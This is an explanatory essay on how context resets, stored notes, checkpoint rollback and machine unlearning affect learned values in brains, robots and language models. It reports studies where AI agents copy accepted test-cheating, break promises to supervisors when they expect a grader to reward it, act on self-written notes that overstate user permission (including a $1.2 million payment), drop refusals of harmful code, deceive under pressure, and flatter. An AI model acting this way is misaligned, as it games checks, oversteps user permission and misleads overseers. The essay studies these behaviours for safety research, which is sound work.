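*Neural Episodic Control* (2017) describes a program that learned Atari games such as Pong largely from a log. It estimates how good a move is from the values it stored for the most similar earlier situations. It also gradually trains a network to judge which situations are similar, so experience changes the network as well as the log.

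Two robots with identical logs could have different values if they looked up different episodes. Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* that people can draw on episodes from days or years ago to suit their current goals. A man tempted to lie may recall only the times when lying worked. His memories are accurate, and the fault lies in how he selects them.

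### How brains combine the two

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) asked why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares old ones. They proposed that the hippocampus stores each new experience quickly and the cortex learns from it slowly.

*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) updated complementary learning systems theory. A network that changes its connections a lot to fit one new experience can overwrite what it has already learned. The hippocampus avoids this by storing experiences separately and replaying them to the cortex, mixed with others. In rats, replay runs about 20 times faster than the original events, so the brain can repeat an event many times during one sleep.

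The brain may also replay some events more than others. Kumaran and colleagues imagine a child who has learned that dogs are usually friendly and then meets an aggressive one. Replaying that meeting more often could change what the child believes about dogs in general. Similarly, a single formative episode could shape someone's values far more than its rarity would suggest.

The theory originally held that the cortex could take years or decades to absorb a memory. Kumaran and colleagues describe rats that spent several weeks learning where to find six flavours of food, then learned two new locations after one visit to each. The rats still remembered the new locations well after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later, but damage to it just before the visits severely impaired learning. The cortex may therefore learn fast when new information fits what it already knows. This finding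 about food locations may not apply to moral learning that conflicts with existing beliefs, as when a child discovers that an admired uncle is a thief.

*Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* cites evidence that, with repeated training, control of behaviour also shifts from the hippocampus to the striatum, a deeper brain region important for habits. If engineers copied this arrangement, the robot might lose most of what it had learned about lost toys if its log were deleted in the first week, but almost nothing if the log were deleted a year later.

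### Byrnes's account of built-in drives

Both kinds of robot need a way to determine what counts as a reward. Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has written a series of posts on how brains do this. He is interested in "brain-like AGI", artificial general intelligence that would work on the same principles as the brain.

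In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex and hippocampus, learns from scratch during a person's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and sends the rewards that train the larger part. Those drives include hunger and pain and, in most people, the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of justice. Many researchers dispute this theory because they think the cortex has more built-in structure than Byrnes allows.

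The innate part of the brain does not represent debt or popularity, so people have to learn desires such as wanting to repay a friend £40. Byrnes nevertheless maintains, in *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, that even the desire for compassion or justice comes directly or indirectly from innate drives. On his account, when a reward arrives, the brain credits whatever the person is thinking about. He describes first taking out a smartphone to check Twitter, and later reaching for it with no idea why, because the action had become attractive in itself.

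That is close to the running-value design, except that the drives send rewards for life, which keeps retraining the values. A robot that learned honesty as a "child" could unlearn it as an "adult" if honesty stopped bringing rewards.

An artificial learner's drives also need not be human. Byrnes says a programmer might build in a drive to increase a company's bank balance. In *Two paths forward*, he calls it a mistake to think that AI safety requires only raising the AI in a loving human family. The AI's drives determine what it finds rewarding in the experiences the family provides, so a robot with a drive for money might learn to value a child's smile only as a sign that the family will renew its subscription.

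### Twenty rewards

A small calculation shows how much the choice of design matters. Let V be the running value that the robot places on returning lost things. It starts at 0, and after each episode the robot moves it a tenth of the way towards the reward, r:

V becomes V + 0.1(r − V)

The first reward of 1 raises V from 0 to 0.1, and the second raises it by a tenth of the remaining 0.9, to 0.19. Each reward leaves nine-tenths of the gap between V and 1, so after n rewards of 1, V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. After 20 rewards it is 0.878.

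A second robot has the same 20 experiences but keeps only a log. When it needs a value, it averages the rewards in the log, or uses the starting value of 0 if the log is empty.

| What happens after the 20 rewards | Running value | Average of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.878 | 1 |
| Someone deletes the whole log | 0.878 | 0 |
| Engineers restore the entire robot, log included, to its state after the fifth episode | 0.410 | 1 |
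| Engineers remove the first five episodes and retrain on the rest | 0.794 | 1 |
| Ten more episodes bring rewards of 0 | 0.306 | 0.667 |

Deleting the log leaves the running value unchanged, but it returns the robot that relies on the log to its starting state. If that robot has no other source of values, its episodic memory is necessary to its character.

The first five episodes contribute only 0.084 to the running value, while the last five contribute 0.410, because each new episode shrinks the effect of earlier ones by a tenth. Under this rule, a formative episode matters less as it gets older, unless the robot replays it or it influences later events.

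Ten unrewarded episodes reduce the running value by about two-thirds, although the robot may still have a complete record of the 20 rewards. So if the children grow up and stop caring about lost toys, the robot may stop returning the toys without having forgotten anything.

### Context resets

Suppose the robot is carrying a purse back to its owner when someone clears its context. It no longer knows where it found the purse or whose it is. As long as the log is on a disk, the robot values returning lost things as much as before with either design, but it may fail to return this purse. Like Ruth, who forgot her debt to Tom, it has lost the facts it needs to act on its value.

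The prediction changes if the episodes exist only in the context. A reset then deletes the log, and the value that depends on it falls from 1 to 0. This could happen with a language model whose good conduct depends on examples earlier in the conversation. *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, a 2026 conference talk, suggests that today's AI systems also have complementary learning systems "in a sense". In a language model, the context is the obvious candidate for the fast learning system.

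### Rollback

Rolling the robot back to the fifth episode lowers the running value V to 0.410. If the log of the 15 missing episodes survives and the robot trains on it, V returns to exactly 0.878. If the robot only reads the log, it learns that it used to return lost things, but it may not value doing so any more than it did before reading. Byrnes makes a similar point about people, who can become addicted to cocaine by using it but not by reading about it.

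Restoring old weights while leaving the log alone should do much less harm to the robot that relies on its log, because all 20 episodes are still there and their average is still 1. But if the rollback also undoes the training of the network that measures similarity, the robot might look up episodes about handbags for sale when it finds a purse.

### Erasure from records and from weights

Deleting episodes from the log has no immediate effect on the running value, but it could have a delayed one. Suppose the robot replays one old reward of 1 after each of the ten unrewarded episodes. V then falls only to 0.569. Without the log, the robot has nothing to replay, and V falls to 0.306. A test on the day of the deletion would therefore miss an effect that might be large a month later.

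For the robot that relies on its log, the effect of deleting episodes depends on which ones remain. Removing five of 20 identical episodes changes nothing. But if the robot has found a purse only once, removing that episode may leave it with no similar episode to use. Some deletion may be useful, since *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* found in simulations that forgetting could improve the performance of programs that use stored episodes to choose actions.

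Erasing the first five episodes from the weights should leave the running value at 0.794. With a rule this simple, an engineer could subtract 0.084 and skip the retraining. That wouldn't work in a large neural network, where, as Kumaran and colleagues explain, the best change to each connection depends on all the others. What the robot learned on the sixth day depends partly on how the first five days had changed it, so there is no separate amount to subtract for those days.

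To remove a lesson from a robot that uses both running values and replay, engineers would have to erase it from both the weights and the log. If they altered only the weights, the robot could relearn the lesson the next time it replayed the log.

### When early values choose later experiences

So far, the rewards have not depended on what the robot did. A real learner partly chooses its experiences, so the order of events can matter a great deal.

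Suppose the robot can spend each evening either finding and returning toys in the playroom, for a reward of 1, or tidying a cupboard, which it values at a steady 0.3. It picks whichever it values more. For the first five evenings, the parents send it to the playroom. By then V is 0.410, so the robot keeps going there without being sent, and V reaches 0.878 after 20 evenings.

Without those first five evenings, V starts at 0 and the robot prefers the cupboard, so it never learns how much the children's thanks are worth and V stays at 0. The earlier figure of 0.794 assumed that the other 15 evenings in the playroom would still happen. Two engineers could therefore both say that they had removed the same five episodes and end up with different robots. Retraining the robot on the remaining recorded evenings produces a helpful one, while letting it learn again from the start without the first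 five produces one that tidies cupboards.

Rollback has a similar threshold. If engineers restore the robot to its state after the fifth evening, it returns to the playroom and rebuilds the value. If they restore it to the third evening, V is 0.271, and the robot heads for the cupboard unless the parents step in again.

Some evidence suggests that early success can narrow later learning. *Why might animals remember?* describes Zeng and colleagues' comparison of three learning programs. The one that chose directly from remembered episodes learned fastest, but it explored less and tended to get stuck with a good strategy instead of finding the best one. A program that trained itself on replayed memories did better in the long run. The comparison measured success at a task, so it supports the general mechanism but not any claim about moral values.

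Curiosity would make the robot less dependent on its first week. If it tried the playroom on one evening in ten regardless of V, it would come to prefer the playroom to the cupboard after four visits, which would take about 40 evenings on average. Byrnes thinks this kind of learner probably needs a curiosity drive, at least early in training.

Byrnes also has a reason to doubt that early episodes matter so much in people. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* argues that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives, yet that their personalities are mostly independent of how their parents raised them. Both claims could be true if strong innate drives lead people with different childhoods to similar values. If so, losing a few formative episodes might not change much. But Byrnes makes an exception for abuse and neglect, and parents are only one influence on a child.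 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that people may come to take pride in whatever interests the cool older children at school. A robot with the same social drive might develop different values if the first person it admired was a swindler.

### Where the comparison with people fails

A person with profound amnesia is most like a robot that has kept its running values but lost its log and can't start a new one. Boswell, who preferred some people to others without remembering that he had met them, is some evidence that human likings can work this way. But the comparison may make memory loss look safer for an artificial learner than it is.

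Most of the well-known patients lost their memories as adults, after the cortex had spent decades absorbing what they learned about other people. A robot that loses its log in its first week has not had that time, and one whose designers never built a way to turn episodes into running values would be just as vulnerable after 30 years.

Damage confined to the hippocampus also leaves the hypothalamus and brainstem intact, so on Byrnes's account the patient's innate drives go on rewarding much the same things as before. Engineers could quickly change a robot's drives, and its values might then drift even if it remembered everything.

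Familiar company can also help preserve someone's behavior after memory loss. K.C. went home to parents who presumably still expected him to be polite, and their reactions could have maintained his manners whether or not he remembered learning them. A robot might become less helpful after an operator clears its memory and sends it to a warehouse where nobody thanks it. The lack of thanks could be as much to blame as the lost memories.

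Human evidence helps least with rollback, because no human has ever had their learning reversed. Dementia can destroy what someone has learned, but it does so by damaging the brain, not by returning it to the healthy state it was in at 25.

However, engineers can run an experiment on robots that neurologists can't run on people. They could make two copies of a trained robot, delete one copy's log, restore the other to an earlier checkpoint, and compare what each does when it finds a purse.

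## Experiments on context resets and stored memories

Researchers have run simpler versions of this experiment on language models. They clear a model's context or change its notes, keep its weights the same, and ask the same questions again.

Language models are the best evidence available, but they do not grow up as children do. Developers train them on vast amounts of human writing and then on examples of how a helpful assistant behaves, so a model has most of its dispositions before its first conversation. The experiments therefore test how a reset affects habits that an already trained model picked up recently. Like cases of adult amnesia, they provide little evidence about how a learner first acquires values.

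### What a model keeps when a conversation ends

When a conversation ends, only the model's weights remain, unless part of the conversation has been saved. Nothing else can carry over, because the same weights and the same text give the same probabilities for every possible reply. Patients with amnesia stayed sad after they had forgotten a sad film, but in a model with fixed weights, no such mood could persist once the text was gone.

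Many language models now work as agents, which can take actions such as editing files or sending messages. Software can save an agent's notes from one session and load them into its context at the start of the next, where they affect its conduct like any other text.

### Drift during a long conversation

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' positions shift before anyone clears the context. They asked each model about moral dilemmas and potentially harmful requests, had it discuss the matter with another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. They also gave it tasks in which its choice of action implied a position. In a separate test, models read long political texts and answered questions about policy. The table gives the share of answers or actions that changed.

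| Model | Answers after a debate | Actions after a debate | Answers after one-sided persuasion with facts | Answers after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 6.7% |

A model can change its answer without changing its values. The researchers chose questions on which models tend to disagree, and a thoughtful person might also change their mind after ten rounds of argument. Some of the change may be ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

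The reading results are harder to explain as open-mindedness. After Grok 4 read a selection of conservative texts, 90 per cent of its answers to ten policy questions shifted. Hiding the 200 sentences most closely related to each question did not change this figure. The general tone of the texts may therefore have mattered more than their arguments, although the results for progressive texts were less consistent.

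Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately and did not test how long they last. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on this in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded the internal activity of three models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) while each answered questions, first in its usual manner and then as each of 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant. They used the difference to measure how far a model had moved from its default character. They then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 exchanges.

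The three models stayed near their default when they helped with programming or writing, but moved away from it when the user confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, so a model's position seems to depend more on that message than on its previous position.

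A model can recover without a reset. In one conversation, the user told Qwen 3 to play an information broker who helped people with insider trading, and it did. After the user asked several ordinary questions about investing, the model's activity returned to the default range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although the earlier conversation was still in its context.

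The scale measures how much a model resembles its usual self, not how good it is. Models playing an angel and models playing a demon were about equally far from the default, but those playing the demon gave more harmful answers. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in long exchanges.

### Asking a model to disregard what it has read

A user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong may ask the model to ignore what came before. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared this request with deleting that earlier text. In the experiment, a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question, such as whether toads are frogs, and then told the model to disregard the pressure.

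Shnaidman tested seven fairly small models on two sets of 500 questions, which gave 14 combinations. Asking the models to disregard the pressure restored the original pattern of answers in only 2 of them, and having the user admit they were wrong did no better. Deleting the pressure from the context restored it in all 14, as we would expect if the weights had not changed.

In the five combinations that Shnaidman examined more closely, the model gave the wrong answer a probability 46 percentage points higher than normal when the whole exchange was in its context. Deleting the more insistent messages reduced the gap to 28 points, and it fell to almost nothing only when all the pressure was removed.

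Qwen 3 partly recovered with the old conversation still in its context, while most of Shnaidman's models did not. This may be because Qwen's user had moved on to other subjects, whereas Shnaidman asked the same question again. Shnaidman's questions were also about facts, and a model might hold a moral position more firmly than a factual one.

### Cheating before and after a reset

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested agents' conduct instead of their answers. Two of the 17 experiments come close to a reset. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were instructed not to write code merely to pass a test, and to report any problem they couldn't solve. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system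 had accepted the work.

In one of the two experiments, agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, where they could not see any teammate's work. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the new one, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. In the other experiment, a fresh agent took over the new problem with only the first agent's written notes. The cheating rate was 39 per cent when the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent when it had not.

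Clearing the conversation therefore removed most of the habit. The reset was incomplete because the notes carried over, and they may explain the remaining seven-point difference if it wasn't chance. A reset also can't make an agent better than its default. About a third of the agents cheated even when neither they nor the agent before them had seen anyone else cheat.

Vaid also edited the record of teammates' work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and penalised its author reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. As in Shnaidman's experiment, a correction helped less than one might hope while the bad example was still visible. Vaid leaves to future research whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

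These two experiments used a single OpenAI model, and susceptibility varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Notes that change later conduct

Vaid's agents passed on notes about one problem, whereas the agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) built up a memory over many tasks. One agent, which used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, summarised its strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it had this memory, and 54.4 per cent with the strategies in its context.

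The agent's weights did not change, so it still had whatever training had made it refuse. The strategies may have led it to treat a harmful request as one more programming task. Telling the agent that the memories were "for reference only" raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent, still well below the original rate. A comparison with unrelated text of the same length would help show whether the content of the memories caused the fall in refusals.

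Another of their tests included something like a formative episode. An agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and kept a record of how each case turned out. Its conduct was stable until about the sixtieth round, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues think it learned from this to associate refunds with good ratings. Deleting that one record and rerunning the later rounds would directly test their explanation.

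In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran a more carefully controlled test of the effects of notes. A user asked an agent to do a minor chore, such as deleting old benchmark results, and told it not to ask for confirmation. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. In one case, it recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and added, "Just proceed."

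In a fresh session, the agent faced a decision with much more at stake. For example, a user asked it to apply settings that would have sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The agent questioned the request in all ten trials without the note and went ahead in all ten trials with the note.

The researchers also gave some agents the full transcript of the earlier chore instead of a note. The table shows how often agents acted without checking first, across 100 everyday scenarios such as cancelling a care visit.

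| Model | No memory | Full transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Liang and colleagues compare transcripts to episodic memory and notes to semantic memory. Three of the five models were affected far more by a note making a general statement about the user than by a transcript of the event behind it. The transcript showed that the user had been talking about a trivial deletion, but the note often left this out. Of 599 notes, 93 per cent recorded broader permission than the user had given the agent.

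The agents may still have cared about harm. The note was wrong about what the user wanted, so they may have acted on a false belief while caring about the user's wishes as much as before. Ruth, the woman with amnesia who relied on her diary, would have been in a similar position if someone had written in it that Tom never wants his money back. But an agent that cared enough about the consequences would still have checked before sending away $1.2 million, as Fable 5 usually did in such cases.

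The notes an agent writes can make its judgment too lenient or too harsh. After an upset user asked for kindness, agents wrote notes that made them more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker of two. After another user complained of careless praise, Opus 4.7 wrote notes that led it to find non-existent flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent.

### Deleting and editing memories

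The "no memory" column in the table above also shows what would happen if someone deleted the note, since the weights never changed. This holds only if no other trace of the chore exists.

Deleting a stored message often doesn't delete the information in it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a secret code, stored the message containing it, and had software summarize the stored messages. They then deleted the original message. When they asked one model for the code, it answered correctly about two-thirds of the time, because the code was still in the summary. Models that had not received the code never produced it. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers removed every summary based on the deleted message or rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages.

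The experiment concerned facts rather than conduct, but a lesson can survive in a summary in the same way. If the agent that granted the refund had already written a note that customers like refunds, deleting the record of the refund would not delete the note.

Editing a note is also less reliable than it sounds. Liang and colleagues found that notes with fairly narrow wording still led to unsafe actions in 79 per cent of tests, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest notes. People who edit an agent's memory therefore need to test how the agent behaves afterwards.

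Researchers also need to compare an agent that has a memory with one that doesn't. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents that handled a stream of emails became less safe over time whether or not they had a memory, because the emails had changed. Without the comparison, the researchers might have attributed the decline to memory.

### A correction about private data

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to answer messages. One morning a man asks whether his neighbour, Mrs Hale, is coming in this week, and the agent tells him that she is seeing a cancer specialist on Thursday. The receptionist then tells the agent never to discuss an appointment with anyone but the patient. The agent follows this rule for the rest of the morning, and at noon someone clears its context.

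| Where the correction is stored | After the reset | If someone also deletes the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the context | Gone | Gone |
| In a file | Still available if the agent reads the file | Gone |
| In the weights | Still there | Still there |

If the correction was only in the context, then on Monday afternoon the agent is as likely to reveal a patient's appointment as it was before the mistake. It won't necessarily do so, because developers usually train models to protect private information, and something in the morning's conversation, such as earlier patients thanking the agent for full answers, may have weakened this tendency. In that case, the reset removes the cause of the mistake as well as the correction.

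If the agent wrote the correction in a file, how well it works depends largely on the wording. "Don't tell people that Mrs Hale is seeing a cancer specialist" protects only Mrs Hale, and it stores the fact that the agent should keep private. "Never discuss appointments" would lead the agent to turn Mrs Hale away when she asks about her own. A rule to leave out names and phone numbers would also be inadequate. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to strip such details from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

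Mrs Hale might then ask the clinic to delete everything it holds about her appointment. Deleting the note that names her would remove the agent's only record of the lesson, and a summary made from the note might still contain her diagnosis. The clinic would do better to replace the note with a general rule about who may hear what, and to rebuild any summaries made from it.

If the developers had trained the correction into the weights, it would survive both the reset and the loss of every file, though restoring an earlier copy of the weights could still remove it.

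The clinic could test whether the lesson itself survived by running two copies of the agent and giving the correction to only one. It would clear both contexts, leave any notes in place, and have someone ask each copy about another patient's appointment. If both refused, their original training would be enough to explain why.

A reset erases the good effects of experience along with the bad. Suppose that by noon the agent had also got into the habit of answering too freely, and had promised Mrs Hale to write to her as soon as her test results arrived. Clearing the context to get rid of the habit would also erase the correction and the promise. Training might make up for the lost correction by giving the model a general respect for privacy, but it can't make up for a promise the agent made to a particular patient that morning.

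The clinic could have the agent save the correction and the promise before the reset and leave out the habit. But the agent still has the habit when it writes the notes, so it might record that patients like full answers.

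## Experiments on rollback and the erasure of training

If the clinic restored last month's copy of its agent's weights, the agent would have the same dispositions it had when engineers saved that copy. To predict what a rollback will undo, researchers need to know when in training each disposition appeared. They can find out by testing checkpoints from different stages of one training run.

### Values at different checkpoints

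Developers first train a language model on human writing (pretraining) and next on example replies (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, they then show the model pairs of replies and make it more likely to produce the better one. Many also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts at a task and makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked four small models during fine-tuning and preference training. At each checkpoint they asked the model 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and another model classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning changed the replies quickly. When one Llama model was fine-tuned on people's real conversations with a chatbot, its neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the increase in the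 first tenth of that stage. Fine-tuning the same model on a different set of examples made it more supportive of immigration. Both sets were created mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views.

Standard preference training had less effect, apparently because the better and worse replies in each pair mostly expressed the same views. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, but some were sizeable, including a 27-point rise in support for action on climate change with one method. They also built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed reply. When they trained a model to prefer the supportive replies, its support for immigration rose by 53 points with one common method but not at all with another, which penalises the model for moving away from its earlier version.

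Restoring the copy saved just after fine-tuning would therefore undo little in some of these runs and much in others. The study covers only stated opinions, so it is not evidence about when models begin to act honestly or considerately.

### Promises and graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying conduct. During reinforcement learning, an automated process called the grader scores a model's attempts. The model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended, and nobody can tell which it has learned while the two call for the same behavior. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model answered 4.

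The researchers took checkpoints from one o3 training run with no safety training. They made two copies of each and trained both on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and faced a programming task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

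| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Beliefs about the grader made far more difference late in training than early on. A rollback to the early checkpoint would remove most of that sensitivity, but it would not restore an honest model. The early checkpoint broke the promise well over 40 per cent of the time before either copy had seen any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest.

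The study also found that later checkpoints sided more with the grader on trivial points of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

It is unclear how widely this applies. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. OpenAI may have used much more reinforcement learning, or a different kind. The new test was also a course project, so it may have missed a small effect.

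Engineers who restore a checkpoint usually want to train the model again, but they can't count on getting the same result. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, started 60 training runs from the same small model. In each run, the model scored its own answers to questions about moral dilemmas, its feelings and the risks of AI. The questions always came in the same order, and the request for a score had two wordings, each used in 30 runs. The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed human-like feelings, one sounded like a loyal member of a political party, and another praised its own answers to earn a high score.

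Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that sets its own rewards probably drifts more than one with a fixed grader. But chance alone can evidently make copies of one model diverge. So after a rollback restores a model's old values exactly, repeating the lost training may not bring back the newer ones.

### Why traits spread during reinforcement learning

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. Suppose a grader checks only whether a model's answers to sums are right, and half of them are. By coincidence, 60 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones contain flattery, so 40 per cent of all answers do. A round of training then makes each right answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely. Right answers now make up 60 per cent of the total, and the share of answers containing flattery rises to 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 per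 cent.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. Then

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and *s*

The covariance is positive when the answers that training makes more likely tend to have more of the trait. In the example, it is 0.04, or four percentage points. The covariance is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

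To test the rule, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model on multiple-choice sums that came with a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and measured how far wrong suggestions swayed the model. The equation closely matched the changes they measured. However, it needs the probabilities from before and after each step, so it can account for a change only after it happens.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers tried to forecast a model's behaviours from the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning. The checkpoint gave a fair indication of which behaviours would appear later, but some became much more or less common. The forecasts improved when the developers also considered how well each behaviour would score. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, uses a simplified model to illustrate a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's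 earlier training shapes how reinforcement learning changes it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. For example, careful indenting helps only with programming, while working out what the grader rewards helps with almost every task. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which reward-seeking won with enough variety, even when it was very rare at the start. This could explain the trend in o3, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary the diversity of o3's training, so their results do not test this explanation.

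These findings also imply that a rollback may work only temporarily. If the restored copy still flatters users occasionally and engineers repeat the training with the same rewards, flattery is likely to spread again. Soubki and colleagues point out that a trait can't spread this way if none of the model's answers show it, but a checkpoint saved before a trait became common usually still shows it occasionally.

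### Retraining and unlearning

Engineers can remove one chosen part of the training, rather than everything after a certain date, by training a new model from scratch on all the other data. This guarantees that the removed examples have no direct influence on the new model, but retraining a large model is extremely expensive.

Machine unlearning is an approximation that takes less computation. Engineers adjust the finished model's weights, typically by making certain answers less likely while rehearsing others so that the model doesn't lose unrelated abilities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the adjusted model behaves like one that never saw the removed material. Good behaviour immediately after unlearning isn't enough to show this, because the material may only be hidden, so a common test is to train the model briefly on something else and see whether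 the material comes back.

Knowledge that a model has apparently unlearned often returns. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes work by Łucki and colleagues in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that unlearning had apparently removed. They concluded that such methods mostly hide knowledge. Removing more material can also bring back what engineers removed earlier. In *CATA* (2026), models that had unlearned how to recognise several categories, one after another, partly recovered the first ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a method that reduces how much knowledge returns but does not stop it completely.

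Leaving material out from the start seems to work better. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered information useful for making biological weapons out of their training data, then trained models from scratch. The models still resisted learning this information after up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material.

### Removing a trait instead of a fact

All these tests concern knowledge or skills. Few studies have tried to make a model unlearn a trait, which is harder to specify because it can appear in many different answers.

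In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from taking on five personas, such as an evil or a sycophantic one, even when instructed to. In one test, a standard method made a model much less likely to reproduce its original rude replies, but its score for forgetting rudeness rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100 because it was still rude in other ways. Two other methods scored above 70, but only because they made the model produce nonsense. Li and colleagues' own method was more successful. It compares the model's internal activity when it answers the same question rudely and respectfully, then adjusts the weights so that a request for rudeness produces activity closer to that of the respectful answer.

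Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove the habit of deceiving from two models while keeping their knowledge. The models knew the answer to a question but gave a false one under pressure, for instance when told to keep the user happy. One approach trained them to answer under pressure exactly as they would without it. This nearly eliminated the deception, but the models also stopped paying attention to their instructions, an ability they had needed both to deceive and to keep secrets when asked, so they no longer kept those secrets.

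Tang and Khanna then trained the models to acknowledge the pressure before answering honestly, and to keep following harmless instructions. Deception fell from 50–67 per cent to 2.5 per cent or less, and the models still kept secrets. But as few as ten steps of training on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception.

Any model might learn to deceive from such training, so Tang and Khanna also tried it on questions that the models had answered honestly under pressure from the start. The models learned to deceive far less readily on these questions, which suggests that unlearning had left part of the old habit in the weights. However, the models may have been surer of these answers, which would make them harder to change. A fairer comparison would use a model that engineers had retrained without whatever taught it to deceive.

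Removal lasted longer in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), which gave a model three sets of linked behaviours and used unlearning to remove one behaviour from each set. After further training on the other behaviour, that behaviour appeared in at least 98 of 100 replies and the removed one appeared in none. This is encouraging, but unlike Tang and Khanna's, the further training did not teach the removed behaviour directly.

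Unlearning one trait can also change others, sometimes for the better. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models became more creative after unlearning sycophancy.

All four studies start with a trait and try to remove it, whatever its source. None removes a particular formative episode and tests whether the value it taught survives.

### Dispositions that outlast their source

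For most traits, it is hard even to identify which episodes to remove. In the arithmetic example, the model learned to flatter from thousands of ordinary sums, none of which taught flattery by itself, so deleting a hundred of them would make almost no difference.

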